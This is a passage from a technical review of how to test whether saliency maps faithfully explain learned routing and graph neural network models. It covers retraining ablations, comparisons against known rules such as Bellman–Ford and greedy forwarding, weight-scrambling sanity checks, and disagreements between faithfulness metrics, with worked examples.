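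### Useful inputs and used inputs

The difference between an input being useful and a model using it is clearest when one input duplicates another. Suppose a node receives each neighbour's queue length twice, once from the neighbour and once from a central monitor, and the two reports always agree. The original model ignores the monitor's report and gives each neighbour a next-hop score of minus the queue length that neighbour reports. Neighbour A has 6 packets waiting and neighbour B has 2.

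| Model and inputs | A's score | B's score | Next hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, true values | −6 | −2 | B |
| Original model, B's own report changed to 10 | −6 | −10 | A |
| Original model, monitor's report on B changed to 10 | −6 | −2 | B |
| New model trained without the neighbours' reports | −6 | −2 | B |
| New model trained without the monitor's reports | −6 | −2 | B |

A correct map gives all the importance to the neighbours' own reports, and changing those reports in the original model's input confirms this. But a model retrained without them performs just as well, because it learns to use the duplicate instead, as a fine-tuned copy of the original can. By the logic of ROAR, this result would count against the map.

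Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one the map describes. To catch duplicated inputs, they recommend testing several levels of deletion. Here, that would show that a model needs at least one of the two reports, but not which one the original model used. If the neighbours' reports became corrupted, the original model would misroute packets, even though the retraining results had suggested that it could do without them.

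Retraining can change which input a model relies on even if nobody removes anything. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) that if two correlated inputs are interchangeable, retraining from a different random seed reverses their order of importance half the time. Of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way. A model may also ignore an input that has no exact copy. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that trained models sometimes learn to ignore inputs that are relevant to the correct answer, and *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) names underfitting and redundancy as causes. A retrained model can then make up for a deleted input by using information that the original ignored.

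A loss of accuracy after retraining without an input is more informative than no loss. If the original model ignored the input, then at least one model without it is as accurate as the original. If careful retraining can't find such a model, the original probably did use the input. This reasoning holds only if the input is removed from every decision and the loss is larger than the usual variation between training runs. The loss also doesn't show which decisions depended on the input.

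### The GATNextHop ablation

Chou and Potika (2026), in *GATNextHop*, applied retraining to a graph attention network that chooses next hops. In this kind of network, nodes repeatedly combine information from their neighbours, and the network learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The model then scores each possible next hop, and a choice is correct if it lies on a shortest path to the destination. They trained the model on 800 synthetic graphs and tested it on 180 real topologies, with random link weights.

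The full model has four inputs for each node:

- degree, the number of neighbours;
- degree centrality, which is degree divided by the number of other nodes in the network;
- betweenness, which measures how often the node lies on shortest paths between other nodes;
- the clustering coefficient, which measures how many of the node's neighbours are linked to each other.

They then trained a separate model with each of these inputs alone. All five models also received the link weights.

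| Node inputs | Accuracy on 200 other synthetic graphs | Accuracy on 180 real topologies |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 85.1% | 84.2% |
| Betweenness only | 85.7% | 84.6% |
| Degree centrality only | 82.4% | 81.8% |
| Degree only | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| Clustering coefficient only | 64.9% | 70.9% |

Betweenness and the link weights are clearly enough for a new model to match the full one. Chou and Potika suggest that the other three inputs add little or nothing and may introduce noise. The evidence for noise is weak, because they report no repeat training runs and the difference is only 0.4 percentage points. The paper divides each input by its maximum value. If that means the maximum within each graph, degree and degree centrality become identical, so the 0.7-point difference between their models is due to chance alone and gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs.

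The results also don't show that the four-input model relied on betweenness. That model has its own learned weights, and it might have reached 84.2% mainly through betweenness or by combining degree, clustering and the link weights. The most informative missing experiment is to retrain without betweenness but with the other three inputs. A clear drop in accuracy would suggest that the full model used betweenness. The 81.8% accuracy with degree centrality alone is weak evidence that such a drop would occur, because a model with all three remaining inputs might do better. A more direct test is to change betweenness in the trained four-input model and check whether its next hops change.

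### Routing agents with different measurements

Manfredi, Wolfe and colleagues (2024), in *Learning an adaptive forwarding strategy for mobile wireless networks*, compared input sets for networks whose devices move. Like the wireless model described earlier, their agents learn by reinforcement and score one candidate at a time. The basic inputs cover a packet's time-to-live and recently visited devices, and each device's queues, number of neighbours, and share of the network within range. Some agents also receive a timer that estimates how long ago a device last met the destination, taking into account other devices' meetings. Others receive the straight-line distance to the destination.

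| Agent's inputs | Result in simulation |
|---|---|
| Basic | Longest delay |
| Basic and timer | Much shorter delay than basic, but more transmissions, and many dropped packets in sparse networks |
| Basic, timer and three other timing measurements | Similar delay to the previous agent, with fewer transmissions and drops |
| Timer, time-to-live, queues and visited devices | More drops and longer maximum queues than any other agent |
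| Basic and distance | Best on every measure |

The last agent did much better than the basic one, which lacks distance, so distance is useful for this task. This is also some evidence that the last agent used distance. But the two agents also differ in size and training data. The first hidden layer has ten units for every input, and distance adds five inputs: one for the current device, one for the candidate and three summaries over the neighbours. By the paper's definitions, this raises the inputs from 26 to 31 and the layer from 260 units to 310. Each agent also collects its own training data by routing packets, so the two agents learn from different experience.

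The length of training affected the results too. Manfredi and colleagues tested agents saved after 60,000 time steps of training. For the agent given all the timing measurements, they also tried a version saved after 46,000 steps. It dropped no packets and made far fewer transmissions than the 60,000-step version, with only a slightly longer delay. They suspect the longer training caused overfitting. Some of the differences between agents may therefore reflect when training stopped rather than which inputs they had. Averaging each result over 50 simulations doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the simulations are run after training has finished.

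Manfredi and colleagues found that the timer and the distance were correlated, but no agent received both. The experiment therefore can't show which of the two an agent given both would rely on.

### Deciding what to measure

Retrained ablation is the right test when an operator is deciding which measurements a network should collect and can train a new model to use them. In the mobile network, measuring distance requires devices to know and share their locations, while the timer requires only a record of their meetings. Manfredi and colleagues conclude that the timer could replace distance where locations aren't available. In GATNextHop, a node can find its degree by counting its own links, but calculating betweenness requires a map of the whole network. The extra information raised accuracy from 81.1% to 84.6%, and an operator can weigh that gain against the effort of collecting it. These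 decisions don't depend on which input an earlier model used, so the operator wants an answer that is, in the terms of Chen, Janizek and colleagues, true to the data, not to one model.

Some differences that make it hard to explain an existing agent are acceptable here. An agent with fewer measurements would collect different experience in use, so it makes sense to let each agent gather its own training data. The hidden layers should still be the same size, and related inputs, such as the five distance inputs, should be removed together. Each input set also needs several training runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

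Sarpong and Commey still consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar inputs, but they note that the computation it requires has kept it to small experiments. Computation is less of an obstacle for small routing models. Chou and Potika trained their four-input model on a laptop in 3 minutes 27 seconds. At that speed, training ten models for each of the 15 possible combinations of node inputs would take less than nine hours. These runs would include the missing experiment without betweenness.

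An operator who wants to know how the agent in service would respond to a sudden failure of location data should change or remove the distances it receives and see where it sends packets. Retraining without distances would not answer this question, because a sudden failure leaves no time to retrain the agent.

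## Can a map be checked against a routing rule that is already known?

A known-rule test checks a model's saliency maps against a decision rule that the model is independently known to follow. It needs no replacement values or retraining. For example, if a router always chooses the neighbour nearest the destination, a map that attributes the choice to queue lengths is wrong.

It is hard to establish which rule the model uses. Researchers usually know which algorithm produced the labels, or correct answers, in the training data, but the model may have learned a different method. Training rewards a model only for matching the labels, and different methods can produce the same labels. If the model did learn a different method, a faithful map will reflect that method and fail a test against the labeling algorithm.

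### Agreement with shortest paths

Chou and Potika computed the labels for GATNextHop, the graph attention network from the previous section, with Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the route with the lowest total link weight. On real topologies, the trained model chose the labelled next hop 84.2% of the time. This accuracy doesn't show that the model learned to find shortest paths, because many other rules would choose the same next hops.

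One reason is that the test networks are sparse. The median network has 25 nodes and 31 links, only seven more links than the minimum needed to connect 25 nodes. Where only one route leads to the destination, every rule that delivers the packet without doubling back picks the same next hop. The median average degree is 2.25, and in a network with that average, picking a neighbour at random would be right at least 44% of the time.

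The training data make the method even harder to identify. A fifth of the synthetic graphs came from a generator that attaches each new node by a single link, which always produces a tree. A tree has only one route between any two nodes, so a model could match every label in those graphs while ignoring link weights.

GATNextHop was right 84.2% of the time with four node inputs and 81.1% of the time with only one of them, degree. If both versions faced the same decisions, they were both right in at least 81.1 + 84.2 − 100 = 65.3% of them, and so chose the same next hop at least that often despite the three missing inputs.

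The model's design also makes it unlikely that it follows Dijkstra's algorithm, which adds up link weights along routes from one particular node to another. The model summarises each node's surroundings, up to three hops away, without knowing which node is the destination. It then scores a candidate next hop from the summaries of the current node, the destination and the candidate.

Only decisions on which the possible rules disagree can show which rule a model follows. Suppose the route with the lowest total link weight starts at a neighbour with few links, while another neighbour is a hub. A model that adds up link weights will choose the neighbour with few links, and a model that favours central nodes will choose the hub.

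### Flawed ground truth in graph benchmarks

Researchers who explain graph neural networks have run into the same problem. In many of their benchmarks, they plant a small shape, such as a five-node "house", in a random graph and train a network to recognise it. They then score an explanation by how well it picks out the planted shape, which they call the ground truth.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) argued in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that comparing an explanation with known ground truth can mislead. They still preferred known ground truth to deletion tests on real data, partly because those tests can miss evidence that appears twice. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a review of explanation methods, lists four problems that Faber and colleagues found in existing benchmarks, and all four could arise in routing.

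| Problem | Effect on the test | How it could arise in routing |
|---|---|---|
| Default answer | The model gives one answer whenever it finds no evidence for another, so no input explains that answer | A model with a separate output for each link uses link 1 unless something favours another |
| Redundant evidence | The model needs only part of the ground truth | A model recognises the best route from its first two links |
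| Trivial explanation | A method that ignores the model scores well | A map always ranks the neighbour's distance first, and the router happens to use only distance |
| Weak or mismatched model | A bad score reflects the model's failings, not the map's | A tester compares a map with the shortest path on a decision that the model got wrong |

The default-answer problem is smaller for routers that score every neighbour with the same function, because any constant in that function cancels in the margin between two neighbours' scores.

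*DT+GNN* (2022) gives a clear example of redundant evidence, using a graph network built from decision trees so that people can read its rule directly. The task was to identify nodes in rings attached to a balanced binary tree. Apart from the root, only ring nodes have exactly two neighbours (degree 2), so the network's rule was to check for nodes with neighbours of degree 2. Its explanation for a ring node was the neighbours of that node's neighbours, and the rest of the ring was unnecessary. A test that compared this correct explanation with the whole ring would give it a lower score.

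Trivial explanations are also a problem in practice. *Distill n' Explain* (2023) found that in most popular synthetic benchmarks, planted and background nodes have almost completely different degrees. A simple baseline would have ranked first among explanation methods for one common type of graph network.

Faber and colleagues built three benchmarks to avoid these problems. The closest to routing is Infection, in which a neural network predicts how many links separate a node from the nearest infected node. The ground truth is the set of links on the shortest path between the two. The test scores only nodes with a unique shortest path, as *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) explains. In that paper's version for a two-layer network, this left 1,057 of 5,000 nodes. Since a packet often has several equally short routes, a routing test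 needs either the same restriction or a scoring rule that accepts any valid route, as *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses for some nodes in a modified version of Infection.

In the original evaluation, no explanation method did well on all three benchmarks, and gradient-based methods had mixed results. More recently, *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tested a method that ranks whole paths through a graph. Its top five paths included the true infection path 94.22% of the time. The paper reasonably assumes that well-trained networks "are expected to use" this path. However, a node is at distance two from an infected node only if none of its direct neighbours is infected, and the ground truth leaves out the links that show this.

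### Perfect accuracy from different rules

Perfect accuracy does not show which rule a model uses. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained three types of graph network to distinguish graphs containing a house-shaped subgraph from graphs containing a five-node ring, and all three classified every graph correctly.

A network can tell the two kinds of graph apart either by recognising the house or by using the average degree of the whole graph. A house has six links and a ring has five, so the average degree is 2.08 in every graph with a house and exactly 2 in every graph with a ring. Fontanesi and colleagues computed integrated gradients for each network and compared the maps with the ground truth for each rule. For the degree rule, they treated nodes with more than three links as important. The score is the chance that a map ranks a randomly chosen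 important node above a randomly chosen unimportant one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Ground truth | Graph isomorphism network | Graph convolution network | Graph echo state network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted shape | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.776 |
| Nodes with more than three links | 0.412 | 0.958 | 1.000 |

Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that the third network had learned the degree rule and that its map was correct. Someone who knew only about the planted shapes would instead conclude that integrated gradients worked perfectly on the first network and much less well on the third.

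However, that conclusion depends partly on the maps, so it doesn't establish the rule independently. On another task, integrated gradients scored at least 0.987 against the degree rule for all three networks, while a different explanation method scored between 0.847 and 1. The paper suggests that gradients favour well-connected nodes when, as here, the node inputs carry no information. A more direct check would be to add one link elsewhere in a graph that contains a ring. This would raise the average degree to 2.08 without replacing the ring with a house, so a network that uses average degree should change its answer.

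### A network that matched greedy forwarding

Besides the four-input model in the running example, Chen and colleagues trained networks with only two inputs, the distances from the current node v and the candidate neighbour u to the destination. These networks were exactly as accurate as greedy forwarding, which always chooses the neighbour nearest the destination.

In the supervised version, each label was the negative length of the shortest route from v through u, with a penalty for long detours. The labels therefore came from shortest paths rather than greedy forwarding. A network with only these two inputs cannot compute shortest paths, so a tester who assumed the model had learned the rule used to make its labels would check the maps against a rule the model cannot follow.

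Equal accuracy is weaker evidence than identical next hops. Chen and colleagues measure the share of origin–destination pairs for which the complete route is short enough. The limit is

shortest route length × ζ × (1 + 0.05),

where ζ is the length of the shortest route divided by the straight-line distance. If two nodes are 4 radio ranges apart and the shortest route is 4.4, then ζ is 1.1 and any route up to 5.08 counts as correct. Two routers could send a packet along routes of 4.5 and 5.0, with different next hops throughout, and both would get credit. They could also fail on different pairs and still have the same total.

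The same paper shows that quite different rules can have similar accuracy. In dense networks, a rule that uses only node stretch and ignores distance was nearly as accurate as one of the learned four-input models.

Chen and colleagues also compared how greedy forwarding ranks a node's neighbours with how true shortest routes rank them. In their sample graphs, the similarity between the two rankings was 0.9 or higher for at least 75% of node-destination pairs. This helps explain why a network trained on shortest-path labels could learn greedy forwarding. But the similarity measure counts every position in the ranking, so it can stay high when the next hop changes. With five neighbours, swapping the top two changes the next hop but leaves the similarity at 0.92.

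The evidence for greedy forwarding is still strong. The comparison covered 16 combinations of network size and density, with 80 random graphs for each, and such a match would be surprising if the next hops often differed. One can also check the neural networks directly, since they have only two inputs. All candidates at a node share the same value for v's distance, so a neural network follows greedy forwarding exactly if its score always falls as the neighbour's distance rises. One can test this on a fine grid covering all realistic values.

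Suppose the network passes. A correct map of its choices must then have these features:

- The chosen neighbour's distance has a negative margin gradient, because increasing it reduces the lead.
- The runner-up's distance has a positive margin gradient.
- No change to v's distance alone ever changes the next hop.

In the running example, greedy forwarding chooses A, at a distance of 2.970, over B, at 3.084. If the score is minus the neighbour's distance, the margin is 0.114 and its gradients are −1 for A's distance and +1 for B's. If the score is minus the squared distance, the choices are identical but the gradients are −5.9 and +6.2. The routing rule therefore determines the signs of these gradients but not their sizes. It also doesn't require the margin's gradient with respect to v's distance to be zero.

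A faithful map of the chosen neighbour's score need not have these features. If u lies on a straight, unobstructed route from v to the destination D, the label is about −d(v, D) wherever u is on that route, so the network may base its scores mainly on v's distance to D.

### How closely the formula follows its network

Chen and colleagues derived the two-line formula in the running example by plotting the four-input network's scores for a node at a distance of 4 with a stretch of 1.2. They used linear regression to calculate the weights for each of the two nearly flat planes in the plot. The formula needs fewer than ten multiplications per score, while the network needs at least 3,200.

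The paper also compares routing accuracy on 50-node graphs at four densities, and describes the formula's accuracy as "close to" the network's. Accuracy is again measured on complete routes, so the formula and the network may choose different next hops more often than their accuracy suggests. The paper doesn't report how often they choose the same next hop or how large the regression's errors are.

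Rounding is not a serious concern for the running example. The published weights have two decimal places, so the weight on a neighbour's stretch could be anywhere between −0.025 and −0.015, and the weight on its distance could be anywhere between −0.015 and −0.005. Within those ranges, stretch favours B by 0.0026 to 0.0043 and distance favours A by 0.0006 to 0.0017, so stretch always matters more and B always wins.

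The fit is a bigger concern. B leads by only 0.0023, so the network would choose A if its output deviated from the fitted plane by slightly more than that in A's favour. The network's surface could look flat in a plot and still deviate enough to change this decision.

These doubts don't affect the earlier results, which treat the formula itself as the model. But the formula is only a hypothesis about how the trained network works. For example, the network receives v's own stretch, but the formula doesn't use it. If a map of the network gives v's stretch some weight, we can check this by changing that input in the network and seeing whether the scores change. The formula can serve as ground truth only for decisions where its next hops, margins and responses to such changes agree with the network's.

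### The gradient of an exact shortest-path calculation

We can also know the rule by starting from an exact algorithm. Even then, a correct gradient map can omit inputs that would change the next hop.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds shortest routes by repeating one update. In the form that Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, give, a node's new distance is

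d(v) = min over neighbours u of [d(u) + w(u, v)],

where d(u) is the neighbour's distance from the previous round and w(u, v) is the cost of the link between them. Here, the distances are costs of reaching the packet's destination.

Suppose neighbour u* alone gives the minimum. A small enough change in any link cost leaves u* the best neighbour, so near the current costs, d(v) = d(u*) + w(u*, v). The derivative of d(v) with respect to w(u*, v) is 1, and any other link can affect d(v) only through d(u*). The same argument at u* gives a derivative of 1 for the next link on the best route, and so on to the destination. The gradient of the minimum cost is therefore 1 for every link on the best route and 0 for every other link.

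Suppose node v can reach the destination through neighbour A at a cost of 3 + 4 = 7, or through neighbour B at a cost of 5 + 3 = 8. The minimum cost is 7, so the next hop is A. The gradient of the minimum cost is 1 with respect to the cost of each link on the route through A, and 0 for each link on the route through B. The table shows what happens when the cost of one link changes.

| Change | Cost through A | Cost through B | Minimum cost predicted by the gradient | Actual minimum cost | Next hop |
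|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | A |
| A's second link rises from 4 to 4.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | A |
| A's second link rises from 4 to 5.5 | 8.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 8 | B |
| B's second link falls from 3 to 2.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 7 | 7 | A |
| B's second link falls from 3 to 1.5 | 7 | 6.5 | 7 | 6.5 | B |

The gradient is exactly right for small changes, but it gives no importance to a link that changes the next hop in the last row. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gives that link no importance. Scaling all the costs up from zero together keeps A's route the cheapest throughout, so the method assigns 3 and 4 to A's links and zero to B's. The attributions add up to 7, as completeness requires.

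The margin gradient is more accurate. The margin is B's total minus A's, 8 − 7 = 1, so it is positive when A leads. Its gradient is −1 for each of A's links and +1 for each of B's. This correctly gives all four links equal importance, since changing any one link's value by slightly more than 1 in the right direction changes the next hop.

The margin gradient can still miss a link. Suppose B also has a direct link to the destination that costs 4. B's best onward route costs 3, so the direct link has a margin gradient of zero. But if the direct link's cost falls to 1.5, the total through B becomes 6.5 and the packet goes to B. A complete account of the choice would have to include routes that are not currently the best for either neighbour.

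The ground truth therefore depends on what the network predicts. In the Infection benchmark, networks predict the length of the shortest path, so the links on that path are the correct explanation. For a network that chooses a next hop, the same ground truth would penalise a map for including B's links, even though the choice depends on them as much as on A's.

### A network with a ten-parameter circuit

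Researchers can sometimes establish a trained network's rule by examining its internal connections. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) did this for a graph neural network trained to compute shortest-path distances. The network has two layers, corresponding to two rounds of Bellman–Ford, and 18,240 internal connections. It was trained on graphs with at most six nodes and tested on 300 graphs with up to 200 nodes.

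Nerem and colleagues had already worked out how few parameters such a network needs. They consider networks that take the minimum over a node's neighbours, as Bellman–Ford does. Each layer contains two small subnetworks, one that processes information from each neighbour and one that updates the node. If each subnetwork has m layers, the whole network has L layers and the task is K rounds of Bellman–Ford, the smallest possible number of non-zero parameters is

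mL + mK + K.

The first term is one parameter for each layer of the update subnetworks, and the second is one for each layer of the neighbour subnetworks used in the K rounds. The last is an extra parameter per round, because a neighbour subnetwork takes both the neighbour's distance and the link cost as input. When m, L and K are all 2, the total is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10.

Nerem and colleagues also proved that a network must closely follow Bellman–Ford on graphs of any size if it comes near enough to the minimum of a training objective. This objective combines the error on a few chosen small graphs with a penalty for each non-zero parameter. In practice, training by gradient descent penalises the total size of the parameters instead, so the proof doesn't directly cover a network trained this way, and its internal connections still have to be checked.

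To find the important connections, He and colleagues changed the network's inputs by setting all link costs to zero and swapping the starting values of the source and the other nodes. They scored each connection in four ways:

- the size of its weight;
- the gradient of the resulting loss with respect to that weight;
- attribution patching, which multiplies the change in the signal entering the connection by a gradient;
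- attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages that gradient over 20 steps between the original and changed inputs.

They then built a circuit around the highest-scoring connections. A circuit is a small set of connections that forms complete paths from the inputs to the output. Every method found the predicted ten-parameter circuit except the plain weight gradient, which needed 12 connections.

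The circuit alone had a test loss of 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit from the network raised the loss to about 21,871. These results, along with the match to the predicted minimum, are much better evidence of the rule the network uses than its accuracy alone. Networks trained from four other random starting points developed circuits that worked the same way but used different neurons.

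The network already generalised well after about 1,000 rounds of training, but its circuit kept changing in ways that accuracy would not have revealed. The circuit shrank from 73 connections at that point to 31 by round 2,000, and reached its final form by round 3,000.

The scoring methods' success is weaker evidence than it seems, because weight size alone was enough to find the circuit. Training had pushed unneeded weights towards zero, so a method that ignored the inputs and gradients could pass the test, much like the trivial explanations that Faber and colleagues warned about. In a less sparse network trained on seven graph tasks, weight size did worse than the other three methods on most tasks. The plain weight gradient, the only method that missed the ten-parameter circuit, often did best.

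All of these scores are for connections inside a network, while a saliency map scores the network's inputs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that gradient maps of routing inputs are faithful, but it does provide a trained network with a well-established rule that someone could use to test them. The example with costs of 3 + 4 and 5 + 3 would suit this test, since both routes have two links and the network performs two rounds of Bellman–Ford. With the packet's destination as the source node, the gradient of v's computed distance should be close to 1 for each cost on the 3 + 4 route and close to 0 for each cost on the 5 + 3 route.

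### A shortcut for breadth-first search

He and colleagues also trained a network to compute shortest-path distances and, at the same time, decide which nodes the source can reach. The reachability labels came from breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from the source one link at a time and ignores link costs. The network received a separate input for the reachability task, equal to 1 at the source and 0 elsewhere.

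It learned to decide reachability perfectly on the test graphs, but mostly by another method. The output for reachability was

−0.2927h + 2.6463,

where h is the value of an internal neuron that represents the shortest-path distance. Nodes that the source cannot reach keep a very large distance, which makes this output negative. If a positive output means "reachable", the network gives that answer whenever h is below about 9.04.

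The circuit for both tasks had 11 of the network's 18,432 connections and was almost identical to the one for Bellman–Ford alone.

| Version of the network | Accuracy on reachability |
|---|---|
| Full network | 1.00 |
| Circuit only | 0.9831 |
| Network without the circuit | 0.8198 |

The last figure is what a model would score by labeling every node reachable. The small gap between the first two suggests that connections outside the circuit also contribute a little, so a faithful map might give some weight to the input intended for breadth-first search, but it should give far more to the inputs that determine distance, including link costs. A tester who took breadth-first search as the ground truth would reject that map, because breadth-first search doesn't use link costs.

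Raising the link costs would show which rule the network follows. The answers from breadth-first search would stay the same, but the formula above implies that the network would start classifying reachable nodes as unreachable once h rose past 9.04. The test graphs did not reveal this difference, even though they were much larger than the training graphs.

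## Why can a map pass one test and fail another?

Tests of saliency maps check different properties, and a map can have one without another. For example, a map can depend on what the model learned but still be a poor predictor of what happens when an input changes.

### Scrambling the model's weights

Adebayo et al. (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers and computed its saliency maps again. This destroys what the model has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot show what the model learned. They randomised the layers cumulatively, from output to input, and also one at a time. They also trained a second classifier on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with the original classifier's.

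| Method | Effect of scrambling on the map |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | Large change |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Almost none |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the maps still looked similar |

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

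The result in the last row is mixed because the inputs stay the same when the weights change. In the running example, gradient times input ranks B's stretch last of the three inputs that affect B's score. If we replace the three weights with random numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, the stretch still comes last in 71% of draws, because its value of 1.060 is much smaller than the two distances, both above 3. If the three inputs were equal in size, it would come last a third of the time. However, its attribution is positive as often as negative. A comparison that ignores signs can therefore suggest that the map barely changed, while one that keeps them shows a large change.

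A scrambled router will often choose a different next hop, which would change the map simply by bringing in another neighbour's inputs. It is better to keep the same two neighbours and explain B's lead over A before and after scrambling, even if that lead becomes negative.

### What a pass or a failure means

A map can also stay the same after scrambling because it was right both before and after. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so even a random network's map may highlight it, as the trained network's should. They designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the image. In one, each image showed two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended on only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted only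 the relevant object for the trained network but both objects for the random one. The evidence is a set of example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation's earlier failure depended partly on the task.

The same problem can arise in routing. Suppose neighbours A and B have equal queues and degrees and differ only in their distance to the destination. Integrated gradients from A's inputs to B's will attribute the whole margin to distance, whatever the weights are. Scrambling the weights therefore leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged, even though that ranking is correct. It makes sense to run the test on decisions where the neighbours differ in several inputs.

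According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, a failure reflects the combination of method, model and task. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the effect of scrambling depends on how the random weights are drawn.

A map can also pass the randomization test just by being noisy. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that random noise passes almost perfectly under the usual similarity measure, because two noisy maps are uncorrelated. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are often noisy, which may partly explain why gradient maps do so well on this test.

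A faithful map should sometimes keep part of its structure when layers are scrambled. If the early layers ignore an input, scrambling only the later layers cannot make the model respond to it, so its importance should be zero before and after. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a layer with a skip connection around it in an image classifier, its outputs remained correlated with the original ones, and a faithful map should reflect that.

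Binder and colleagues also found that two tests gave conflicting results. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in a test that scrambled the model's weights, but much better than all three in a deletion test that blurred the top-ranked regions. They conclude that scrambling the weights can show whether a method passes or fails, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

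For most purposes, a map must still pass the weight-scrambling test to be useful. If scrambling the weights changes how a model uses its inputs but leaves the map the same, the map can't help debug that model. Adebayo and colleagues allow an exception for questions that the network's architecture alone can answer. But passing is never enough, because a program that converted the weights into arbitrary importance numbers would pass too.

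### When faithfulness measures disagree

Deletion and insertion tests both run the original model, yet they can rank the same methods in opposite orders. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) compared 11 standard methods on two image datasets and two networks. Integrated gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score in all four dataset-network combinations, probably because its top-ranked pixels are scattered. Removing scattered pixels can quickly disrupt a classifier's prediction, but inserting a few of them on a blank background provides very little information about the image.

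Zhang and McMillan then built maps by searching directly for the pixel order with the best insertion score. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50 network, these maps scored 0.849 for insertion, compared with 0.566 for the best standard method. For deletion, where lower is better, they scored 0.207, which was worse than any standard method.

To see how this happened, the researchers switched off the internal channels that supported the original prediction until its probability had halved. The optimised maps kept 82% of their insertion score, compared with 38% to 46% for the eight standard methods in the main comparison. The selected pixels were therefore producing the right answer largely through other parts of the network. Switching off channels can itself create unnatural internal states, but the difference is large. A routing map tuned to do well on one test could have the same problem.

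Shanklin and colleagues proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree, even in a tiny model with no noise. Their example has four inputs, each on or off, and a score of 20 when all are on. Turning off inputs 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three maps, using the top two inputs of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

| Importance of inputs 1 to 4 | Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
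|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure gives its best score to a different map. The map in the top row predicts the effect of every single deletion exactly. But it ranks inputs 1 and 2 highest, and they score only 1 on their own, so it has the worst sufficiency. The bottom map has the best comprehensiveness because deleting its top two inputs, 3 and 4, leaves only inputs 1 and 2.

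The paper describes a measure by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements. It sets four conditions:

- The choice of altered inputs may depend on the map and on reference data fixed beforehand, but not on further runs of the model.
- Each judgement may use the model only through its scores for the original and altered inputs, and must depend on at least one of those scores.
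- The combined result depends only on the distribution of judgements. If each judgement is a single number, raising one never lowers the result.
- The map must affect the choice of altered inputs, the judgements, or both.

Eight published measures fit this description, and each tests one of three things about a map. Infidelity tests whether the map's values predict how the score will change when inputs are disturbed. Comprehensiveness and deletion curves test whether disturbing the top-ranked inputs changes the score, while sufficiency and insertion curves test whether those inputs are enough to support the choice. ROAR doesn't fit the description because it retrains the model.

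Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no measure is correct for every purpose. They recommend justifying the choice of measure by what the explanation covers, the rules that apply to it and its purpose, and reporting that justification. They present no experiments on trained models, but they work through an example based on the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice.

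A network operator looking for the single most effective repair faces the same choice. Here, the operator could find that repair by changing one input at a time. This method would find nothing if either of two faults were enough to cause the whole effect, because repairing one would leave the other in place.

### Whether the measures are reliable

A measure may suit the question and still give inconsistent results. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested for this with methods that psychologists use to assess tests of people. The researchers used four saliency methods and an edge detector to make maps for a classifier that was 86% accurate on small photographs. They scored the maps by deleting the most important pixels first, by deleting the least important first, and by correlating each pixel's importance with the effect of changing it.

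One study tested whether a measure ranks saliency methods consistently from image to image, whether the methods' scores rise and fall together, and whether different measures agree about the same method. The measures could be unreliable for individual maps, were sensitive to details of the calculation, and did not appear to measure the same property. The experiments covered one model and one dataset, so the measures may be more or less reliable elsewhere.

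For consistency between images, Tomsett and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o/D_e,

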